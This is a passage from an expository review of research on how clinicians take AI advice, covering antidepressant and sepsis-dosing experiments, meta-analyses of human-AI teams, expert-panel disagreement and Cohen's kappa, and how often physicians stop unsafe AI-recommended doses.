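Averages can also mislead. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British general practitioners to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in hypothetical patients, then showed them the estimate from an established risk calculator. The average weight of advice was 0.54, meaning that doctors moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the calculator's, but only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Doctors kept their original estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's in 27%.

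A clinician cannot prescribe something midway between sertraline and venlafaxine, so the nearest equivalent in the antidepressant experiment is the share of decisions that the advice changed, roughly 4% for correct recommendations and 16% for incorrect ones. Both figures are far below the general practitioners' 0.54, but the tasks were very different. The general practitioners had to commit to an estimate and then reconsider it after seeing the advice, and they used a real calculator rather than a series of unknown models.

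### Would the gain and loss stay the same?

The formula's predictions for better tools assume that *g* and *h* stay fixed as errors become rarer, but they may well change, because people tend to rely more on advisers they consider good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. In an earlier experiment that Pálfi and colleagues cite, participants answering general-knowledge questions gave the advice an average weight of 0.26 if their adviser was poor and 0.52 if their adviser was good.

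More trust would increase *g*, but it could also increase *h*. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* offers fairly weak evidence for the increase in *h*. With the more transparent of two displays, people rejected wrong advice less often when the automation was more reliable. The evidence is weak because reliability had no significant effect on these rejections across both displays.

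The balance depends on whether *g* or *h* grows faster. If both doubled, the benefit of a tool that is right 90% of the time would double too. If only *h* grew, the benefit would disappear once the harm from a wrong recommendation rose from 0.058 to 0.243. For that to happen, clinicians would have to accept about two-thirds of the bad advice that they now mostly reject.

But clinicians may not notice that a tool has improved. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to an AI adviser's quality only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A psychiatrist waits weeks to learn whether an antidepressant worked, so *g* and *h* might change more with a tool's reputation than with its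 accuracy.

The formula also weights good and bad choices equally, but a drug that dangerously raises a patient's blood pressure may do more harm than a well-chosen drug does good. If so, the real break-even point is higher.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from outside psychiatry. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standardised units (similar to Cohen's *d*), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

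The results varied widely, depending largely on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, an AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and it is a problem for clinical tools because hospitals have most reason to buy those that outperform their users.

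The simulated antidepressant tool was better than its users, so the second pattern applies. Clinicians with the tool scored 0.75 standardised units below the tool alone, somewhat more than the typical shortfall of 0.54. More unusually, they gained nothing over working alone, whereas people in the pooled experiments where the AI was stronger typically improved on their own performance by 0.74 when they used it. The antidepressant experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much people usually benefit from good advice, though it fits the general finding that they miss much of the possible benefit.

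As long as a clinician has to sign the prescription, the more practical comparison is between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it. If software could lawfully and safely prescribe by itself, and did better than clinicians using it, that would be a serious objection to involving them.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind that result included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers. When people had explanations but no feedback of this kind, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18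 to 0.48. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. The paper also acknowledges that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and feedback on antidepressants is both delayed and noisy.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the studies had tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. But the two analyses share almost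 no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

Pooled evidence on clinicians is still sparse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the two studies with comparable scores for diagnosis and management, help from the models raised scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The expected range in a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with the model did not always do better than the model did by itself.

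## How a correct prescription is decided when experts disagree

In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians chose worse drugs when the advice was incorrect. Five psychopharmacologists' ratings were the standard for both the drugs and the advice, because nobody can know which drug would have worked best for a hypothetical patient. Most researchers in the field set their standards similarly. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 789 evaluations of language models that nominally involved treatment, and found that 702 (89%) took guidelines or human opinion as the right answer.

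Even Kaul and Khurshid, who criticize the use of expert panels, accept that a panel's majority view usually has a smaller error than the average individual clinician. But the majority view means less when the experts disagree widely.

### What a five-person panel can conceal

Five experts rated each drug 0, 0.5 or 1, and the drug's score was the most common rating. Suppose three experts rate drug A as 1 and two rate it as 0, while two rate drug B as 1 and three rate it as 0. Drug A scores 1 and drug B scores 0, although their average ratings are 0.6 and 0.4. A clinician who picks drug B gets no credit, even though two of the five experts gave it the highest rating.

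If two of the five experts choose one rating, two choose another and one chooses the third, there is no single most common rating. Jacobs and colleagues do not report in their article how they broke such ties or how closely the experts agreed. A score of 0 could therefore mean that all five would avoid the drug or that 0 was only narrowly the most common rating.

This makes the clinicians' baseline score of 0.357 hard to interpret. They may have prescribed poorly, or sensibly but in ways that five specialists from the north-eastern United States did not favour. A useful check would be to score each panel member's first choices against the ratings of the other four. If the experts averaged 0.6, that would be a more realistic maximum score than 1.

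Specialists often disagree widely. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit in which three urologists judged which of an AI system's warnings about 124 consultations were meaningful. They agreed so little that the system's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement the researchers used. Psychiatrists may not even agree on the diagnosis. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which specialists' agreement on major depressive disorder was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

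Sylolypavan and colleagues also found that a simple majority vote can be a poor way to combine opinions. Eleven intensive-care consultants rated how ill patients were in the same 60 cases. The researchers trained models on these ratings, then tested the models on patients who were known to have died or left intensive care alive. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 out of 1. One trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose ratings followed the most predictable patterns scored 0.438. Both scores are low and the training set was tiny, so the result is a reason to be cautious about majority votes more than evidence for this way of selecting consultants.

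Researchers can also keep the disagreement instead of settling it by vote. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently judged 50 cancer cases, and the researchers kept the oncologists' differences as data. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the whole range of expert opinion. In the antidepressant experiment, that could mean scoring a choice of drug B as 0.4 instead of 0. This is fairer to clinicians with a defensible minority view, but a mistake that many experts share would still earn credit.

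### Experts who disagreed with the experts

Roy Perlis, a co-author of the antidepressant experiment, later led a study of treatment-resistant depression in which experts clearly disagreed. The term roughly means depression that persists after several treatments. According to *Next-Step Treatment Options for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026), the condition has no standard definition, and guidelines often group treatments together without clear priorities.

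For *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression* (2025), Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues wrote 20 vignettes based on patterns in health records. Two expert psychopharmacologists ranked the five best next drug treatments for each vignette and listed those that were poor or contraindicated (unsafe given the patient's condition or other medicines).

The researchers then gave the vignettes to Qwen 2.5:7B, a small language model, along with a summary of published guidelines. They ran each vignette 16 times, for 320 runs in total, varying the patient's gender and race to check for bias. They also compared the panel's rankings with the choices of a convenience sample of community clinicians and a second group of expert psychopharmacologists.

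| Who chose | Matches with the panel's best choice | Share (95% interval) | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with guidelines | 114 of 320 | 35.6% (30.6 to 41.0%) | 0.34 (0.28 to 0.39) |
| Community clinicians | 12 of 91 | 13.2% (7.7 to 21.6%) | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.18) |
| Second group of experts | 9 of 140 | 6.4% (3.4 to 11.8%) | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) |

The model never chose a drug that the panel considered poor or contraindicated, and changing the patient's gender or race made no meaningful difference.

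Surprisingly, experts in the same specialty picked the panel's first choice about one time in 16 (last row). Community clinicians picked it more often, although the samples are small enough that the gap could be chance. The test was also strict, since picking the panel's second choice would count as a miss.

The model's interval is probably too narrow, because it is the width expected from 320 unrelated cases, and the study had only 20 vignettes, each in 16 versions. If the model gave the same answer to all 16 versions of each vignette, the interval would be roughly 18 to 57%. The model's lead over the second group of experts is probably still real.

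That lead may only reflect that the panel and the model both relied on guidelines, so it doesn't show that the model prescribes better than specialists. Kaul and Khurshid examined a benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians, and traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. In practice, clinicians follow guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Experts who know they are setting a standard may give the guideline answer, which a model can easily reproduce when it has the guideline text.

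The textbook answer can be wrong for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who was taking furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, for swelling in her feet. The swelling was a side effect of another of her drugs, diltiazem. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which solved the problem. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites medical guidelines, recommended more furosemide.

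### Cohen's kappa and the meaning of accuracy

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each answer yes to half of a set of questions. They would agree on 50% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5.

Chance agreement is rare when there are many drugs to choose from. The language model's results imply a chance rate of only about 2%, so its kappa of 0.34 is close to its raw agreement of 35.6%. For the second group of experts, the observed agreement of 6.4% is not far above the chance rate of roughly 3.5%, so knowing the panel's first choice would hardly help predict this group's choice.

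Adjusting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In a study of bipolar depression, summarised in Mass General's *Artificial Intelligence Promising As a Decision Support Tool When Treating Bipolar Depression*, a language model matched the experts' best choice for 51% of vignettes, but its kappa was only 0.31. Those figures imply that about 29% of choices would have matched by chance, presumably because a few drugs were the best choice for many patients.

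Verbal labels for kappa are not much help because researchers apply them inconsistently. Mass General calls 0.31 "fair", Perlis and colleagues call 0.34 "moderate", and both values would be "minimal" on the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use.

Kappa cannot show who is right. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with 5,105 cases in which the language model GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether a medical answer was factually accurate. The model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The same judgements could have arisen if the model were right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians 87.6%, or if the model were always right and the clinicians 78.5%.

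In Perlis and colleagues' study, a small language model agreed with an expert panel much more often than other specialists did. This is probably because several drugs were reasonable for each patient and the specialists ranked them differently, rather than because the model is much better at choosing antidepressants. "Accuracy" in such a study mostly means agreement with the particular people on the panel.

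The accuracy score in the antidepressant experiment has the same weakness, but probably to a lesser degree. The expert panel could rate several drugs as best, and clinicians got half credit for choosing a fair one. The patients had also tried only one SSRI, so the next step was clearer than in treatment-resistant depression. Still, a score of 0.357 is not good evidence that psychiatrists usually prescribe badly.

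### Ruling out only contraindicated drugs

One alternative is to count a prescription as wrong only if it is contraindicated. Experts should agree more easily on which prescriptions are dangerous than on which is best, and dangerous prescriptions are the errors a clinician most needs to catch.

This standard is weak because so many choices meet it. Perlis and colleagues' model met it every time, although it missed the panel's best choice in nearly two-thirds of runs. A tool could avoid every contraindicated drug and still be no help in choosing among the rest. Conversely, according to the review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, GPT-4 often selected appropriate antidepressants but also included poor or contraindicated ones in many evaluations.

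The boundary is also not always sharp. For instance, venlafaxine was questionable but not forbidden for the patient with heart disease. Official drug labels don't settle such cases, because they are meant to limit what manufacturers can claim in marketing. Kaul and Khurshid point out that in some fields 30 to 80% of prescriptions are for uses not on the label.

### Scoring against patient outcomes

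Patients care about getting better, but it is difficult to judge a prescription by whether they do. Vignettes have no outcomes to check, and one real patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the clinician chose well. Only about a third of patients reach remission on their first antidepressant, so even an excellent choice will fail more often than it succeeds, and a patient who recovers might have recovered on any of several drugs.

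Researchers can instead compare groups of patients, ideally by assigning treatments at random, but the groups have to be very large. A trial would need nearly 1,500 patients in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise in remission from 35% to 40%. Trials also have dropouts and unrepresentative participants, and they estimate average effects, so they may not show which drug is best for any one person.

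### Estimating a policy's value from past records

Hospitals have records of millions of treatment decisions, which could be used to help decide which prescription is correct. A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient based on what is known about them. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) defines a policy's value as the average outcome if everyone received the treatment it assigns.

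The records show only what happened with the treatment each patient actually received. A common way round this is to give more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy would have done:

weight = probability that the policy chooses the treatment / probability that clinicians choose it

Suppose clinicians gave escitalopram to a quarter of patients of a certain kind, and the policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who received it gets a weight of 1 / 0.25, or 4, and the others get 0. The weighted average outcome estimates the policy's value.

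For a series of decisions, the weights multiply and the number of usable patients falls quickly. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows this in intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The learned policy made a new decision every four hours, and the average stay lasted 13 decisions. If clinicians had an even chance of agreeing with the policy each time, only one such stay in 8,192 would match throughout. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had treatment that matched the policy.

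Those few patients were also unusual. Under one estimation method, a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs appeared to perform better than all the others, because the estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, estimated that their policy was better than clinicians' decisions for 500 patients. But the patients were weighted so unevenly that all 500 provided about as much information as 1.9 equally weighted patients. They also used a second, model-based method, and they caution that their estimates are not treatment effects.

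Choosing a first antidepressant is a single decision, so the weights don't multiply, but the records may still omit some of the reasons for the choice. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules in Longitudinal Studies with Covariate-Driven Observation Times* (2022) used the records of 31,120 British patients who took citalopram or fluoxetine. The fluoxetine patients were three years younger on average and about twice as likely to have started treatment between 1998 and 2005. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences like these, but not for a clinician's unrecorded impression that a patient was fragile. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain everything relevant.

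*Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) warns that a policy learned from records may also fail to account for contraindications. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues against handling a dangerous drug only by assigning it a large penalty, because an optimiser may still select the drug if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. It seems better to exclude such drugs first and then compare the rest by their outcomes.

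### What the experiment shows without an agreed standard

The best defence of the antidepressant experiment is that its main finding is a difference between conditions. Jacobs and colleagues varied the advice but applied the same ratings throughout. If the panel was too harsh, it was equally harsh whether clinicians saw incorrect advice or none. Scores therefore fell with incorrect advice because the recommendations changed what clinicians chose, not because the panel was harsh.

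Whether the recommendations changed prescribing for the worse depends on the panel's ratings. If the five experts had rated the drugs at random, clinicians who followed the advice would still have scored higher when it was "correct" and lower when it was "incorrect", because the same random ratings would have determined both the advice and the scores. The break-even point of 68% also depends on the ratings. If some of the drugs rated 0 were actually acceptable, incorrect advice did less harm than calculated.

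The ratings were surely better than chance, since every vignette included a reason to avoid certain drugs. Some prescribing choices are also wrong even if experts disagree about the best alternative. For example, prescribing paroxetine is a mistake when it will raise another of the patient's medicines to a harmful level.

Researchers could measure a tool's influence without an expert panel by counting how much more often clinicians choose a drug when the tool recommends it than when they see no advice. They would then need experts only to identify which of those changes put a patient in danger.

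## Drug dosing in intensive care: experiments on screen and in a simulated ward

Researchers at Imperial College London measured how far advice changed the doses that intensive-care doctors chose when treating sepsis, in one experiment on a computer screen and another in a mock hospital ward. Because a dose is a number, they could measure the change without first deciding which dose was right. Only the ward experiment needed specialists to judge which recommendations were dangerous.

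### Fluids, vasopressors and the lack of a best dose

Sepsis can make blood pressure fall too low to supply the organs. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, usually noradrenaline, which tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs and kidneys, and too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

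Nobody has established the best dose of fluid or vasopressors. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM)'s *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult, but rate the evidence as low-certainty. If the patient's circulation is still poor after that, the guidelines accept giving further fluid either generously or sparingly. For vasopressors, they give a target blood pressure and leave the dose to the clinician.

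Large trials have not settled the matter. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) reviews several that compared sparing with more generous fluids. In one with 1,554 patients, 42.3% of the sparing group and 42.1% of the standard group died within 90 days. In another with 1,563 patients, the figures were 14.0% and 14.9%. Nearly all the patients had received a lot of fluid before entering the trials, so very sparing treatment from the outset remains untested. Starting vasopressors early does not uniformly improve survival, according to the review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*.

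Competent doctors choose quite different doses for the same patient, so a recommendation that differs from a doctor's own plan could be a mistake, an improvement or just another reasonable option.

### The on-screen experiment

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor completed 16 trials, the first four for practice. In each trial, they read a real patient's anonymised data and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

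The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system that members of the same team had helped develop. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the greatest total reward. Here, the reward was for keeping patients alive. The developers trained the system on the records of 17,083 patients from intensive-care units in Boston. It sorts patients into 750 groups by condition and recommends a dose of each drug for each group.

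Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In the baseline condition, they saw only the patient's data. In the peer condition, they also saw a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. The other two conditions showed the AI Clinician's doses, either alone or with an explanation listing five patient characteristics.

The table shows how far the average doses for the same patients differed from baseline. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

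| What doctors saw | Change in fluid dose (ml an hour) | Change in vasopressor dose | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | No |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 | Yes, for both drugs |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | Yes, for both drugs |

These are sizeable changes. An extra 90 ml an hour would add up to more than two litres over a day. Because increases and decreases counted equally, the figures measure how much doses changed, not how much closer they came to the advice. They also don't indicate whether the changes were good for patients, since the researchers did not classify any recommendation as right or wrong.

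Nagendran and colleagues conclude that AI advice influenced doctors more than information about their peers did, but the evidence for this is weak. One effect was significant and the other was not, but 70 and 90 ml an hour are fairly close, and the published comparisons are all with baseline, not between the two effects. The peer information also showed the spread of doses that doctors had given, which probably resembled what the participants would have done anyway. In a later study of sepsis decisions, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), seeing what peers had done led many clinicians to second-guess their first choice, particularly when the peers agreed.

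### Explanations that did not add influence

Doctors' doses changed about as much with the explanation as without it. The doctors also spent about as long on each decision, 83 seconds with the explanation and 79 without, so they may not have studied it closely.

The explanation was also of limited use for judging a dose. It listed the five characteristics on which the patient most resembled the average member of the group the AI Clinician had placed them in. A doctor could see from this list why the patient was classed as typical of the group, but not why the recommended dose would suit that group. Some participants said the listed characteristics did not make physiological sense.

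Doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, with averages of 2.22 among those still in training and 1.97 among senior doctors on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. Usefulness ratings were a poor guide in the antidepressant experiment too.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin, 2023) found a related gap between opinion and behaviour when 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions about sepsis patients. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but their agreement with particular recommendations varied. They often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call "negotiation".

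General attitudes to AI did not predict behaviour well either. Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors before the experiment how enthusiastic they were about AI, and found no significant link between their answers and how close their doses were to the AI's. Vinas and colleagues found that the meaningless labels in their drug experiment swayed most physicians, whatever they thought of AI or the system's reliability. Hospitals therefore can't rely on sceptical staff to resist bad advice.

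In the on-screen experiment, doctors saw the advice before choosing a dose, so nobody knows what a particular doctor would have prescribed without it. The researchers could only compare groups of doctors who had seen the same patient under different conditions. In their next experiment, they recorded each doctor's own dose before showing the advice.

### A ward round with a mannequin and a scripted nurse

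Festor and colleagues recruited 38 intensive-care physicians for a simulated ward round. Each wore eye-tracking glasses and entered a room containing a patient mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standardised answers.

Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician went through the same steps:

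1. Assess the patient and state a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline for the next hour.
2. Rate their confidence and say whether they would like a senior colleague's help, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves.
3. Look at the AI's recommended doses and say how far they agreed with them.
4. State their doses and confidence again, and say again whether they wanted help.
5. Say whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

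The last question separated disagreement from alarm. A physician might prefer a different dose but see no harm in the AI's.

The researchers invented the recommendations. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, meaning they involved an extreme overdose or underdose of at least one drug. Each patient scenario had a safe and an unsafe version, and different physicians saw different versions. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust in the tool. The researchers did not tell the physicians about individual errors, only that the tool had performed well on past records and had not yet been tested on new patients.

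### How often physicians stopped the AI

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They could tell the two apart, but would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

In the paper's abstract, the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice is higher, at 92%, because it also counts physicians who would not have stopped the AI but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose. This is plausible, but physicians had asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation, so a request did not necessarily mean they had noticed something wrong. The rate rose to 57% after unsafe advice, so some of the extra requests probably reflected real concern. The 83% is still the better measure of how often physicians themselves caught the error.

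Junior physicians, those with less than five years in intensive care, stopped unsafe recommendations about as often as senior ones (79% and 83%), but were much more likely to ask for a second opinion (70% compared with 28%). A hospital that relied on juniors to check such a tool would therefore need seniors available.

The 29% figure is harder to interpret. It would indicate under-reliance if the safe doses were better than the physicians' own, but "safe" only meant that the dose was not extreme. Since doctors disagree so much about dosing, some of these refusals may have been reasonable.

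Frequent refusals would matter more if dangerous advice were rare. In the experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, and physicians stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as before, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 97% of the stopped recommendations would be safe. Physicians might then come to see stopping recommendations as a routine nuisance, or the hospital might stop using the tool.

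For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind after the physician had decided whether to stop the AI. Only two of the 38 physicians changed their decision. Both were junior and switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Two people are too few to give a reliable rate, and a trusted colleague might be more persuasive than a researcher with a script.

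### Rejecting a dose but still moving towards it

Physicians changed at least one of their doses in 46% of trials after seeing the recommendation. The average change in fluid dose was 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses changed more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

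An extreme recommendation leaves clinicians more room to change their dose, which may help explain why the vasopressor result looks alarming. The weight of advice, which is the change in dose as a share of the distance between the initial and recommended doses, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Among the physicians with usable eye-tracking data, final vasopressor doses were on average 0.04 away from safe recommendations and 0.30 away from unsafe ones. In the full group, doses changed by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. If those changes were all towards the advice, physicians closed about a fifth of the original gap in both cases (0.01 of 0.05 and 0.08 of 0.38). The calculation mixes averages from two overlapping groups, so it is only an illustration.

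This makes the figure of 83% less reassuring, because physicians can recognise that a dose is too dangerous for a machine to give and still prescribe closer to it than they otherwise would. Seeing an extreme dose may make a moderately high one seem more reasonable.

The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion. This is somewhat reassuring, because in a real unit a senior colleague might correct many of the doses that the advice had changed, as long as one was free and had not seen the same recommendation.

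### What the eye-tracking glasses recorded

The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 physicians. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where these physicians looked, measuring attention by counting fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

The AI screen showed the recommended doses and four explanations at once:

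- a description in words of how much better the model rated its recommended doses than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death if the doses changed
- the five patient characteristics that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model during training

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not statistically significant.

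The eye-tracking data do not support the idea that explanations help users catch errors, but they also test it poorly. With only 19 physicians, the experiment was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. More importantly, the explanations for a given patient were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. A physician might have noticed that the explanation fitted the dose badly, but the explanation itself contained no faulty reasoning to find.

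The physicians nevertheless rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave the past cases only 1.4. As in the on-screen experiment, the ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, because they did not correlate with how much physicians looked at each explanation.

Physicians also did not look at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the physicians were not trying to work out why the recommendation might be wrong. A simpler explanation is that they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could recognise a wildly different dose as dangerous without checking again. A subtler error might have required a second look, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have taken one.

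### Why physicians caught most of the errors

The physicians in the simulated ward failed to stop 17% of unsafe doses, and by the rough estimate given earlier, wrong advice changed about 16% of choices in the antidepressant experiment. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that clinicians in both experiments resisted most of the bad advice. The antidepressant experiment also scored what clinicians finally prescribed, and wrong advice led them to choose worse drugs. On that kind of measure, bad advice affected the ward physicians too.

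The frequency of errors does not explain the contrast, because one recommendation in three was wrong in both experiments. Three other differences might.

**The unsafe doses were extreme.** In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) had earlier defined four hazards that they considered "obviously" dangerous. These included giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who had accumulated more than 10 litres and showed other signs of overload. The unsafe recommendations in the ward followed the same approach, and when the researchers piloted them on other doctors, 93% of judgements agreed with the intended label. The venlafaxine that Jacobs and colleagues recommended for a patient with heart disease was a much less obvious mistake.

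Even "obvious" hazards vary in how wrong they look to clinicians. In the Boston records, clinicians gave the maximum vasopressor dose in only 2.5% of instances of high blood pressure. But when blood pressure was very low, they gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid, another of the four hazards, in 54% of instances. Some of those patients may have been well enough to tolerate low pressure, for reasons missing from the records. A recommendation to do nothing could therefore be harder to recognise as an error than a massive overdose.

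Studies in which the AI's errors were harder to spot have had worse results. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues' *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the poor advice was weak but not extreme. Physicians adopted the AI's exact plan about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, though they often improved poor advice by adapting it.

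The physicians chose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, so a physician who had just decided on a low dose of noradrenaline would immediately notice if the AI's dose was several times higher. In the antidepressant experiment, the recommendation was on the screen from the start, so a clinician could begin with it and look for reasons to accept it.

Physicians who chose a dose before seeing the advice still changed their prescriptions in nearly half of the trials. Fluid doses moved about as far after safe advice in the ward (80 ml an hour) as on screen (90 ml an hour), where doctors had not chosen a dose beforehand. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments measured the change differently.

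**The researchers asked physicians whether to stop the AI.** Physicians had to imagine a machine giving the dose without them, which encourages them to look for danger. The clinicians choosing antidepressants were not asked this. Because the ward physicians were asked about every patient, they may also have suspected that some recommendations were meant to be stopped. The question came after they had stated their final dose for each patient, so it could not have affected the first patient's dose, but it could have made them more cautious with later patients.

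### Which explanations the experiments can separate

Physicians in the ward experiment stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe recommendations but only 29% of its safe ones. They must have been responding to the doses it recommended, because the procedure and the patients were the same for safe and unsafe advice. In every trial, physicians chose their own dose first and answered the question about stopping the AI, and each patient appeared in both a safe and an unsafe version.

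But every physician chose a dose first and was asked about stopping the AI. Both steps might have made dangerous doses easier to notice, and the experiment cannot show how much either helped. It also included no moderately unsafe doses, so it cannot show how quickly the 83% would fall as errors became less obvious. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses could have inflated the figure.

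Comparing the ward experiment with the antidepressant one does not fill these gaps, because the two differed in too many other ways. The ward physicians worked in person, under observation and without time pressure, while the antidepressant participants answered online and some may have been careless. Choosing a drug is also a different task from setting a dose. The dosing task was itself somewhat artificial, since intensive-care physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it.

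To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the factors behind them independently. They could randomly assign physicians to choose a dose before or after seeing the advice, ask only some of them about stopping the AI, and include both moderate and extreme errors. Testing all eight combinations would require far more than 38 physicians.

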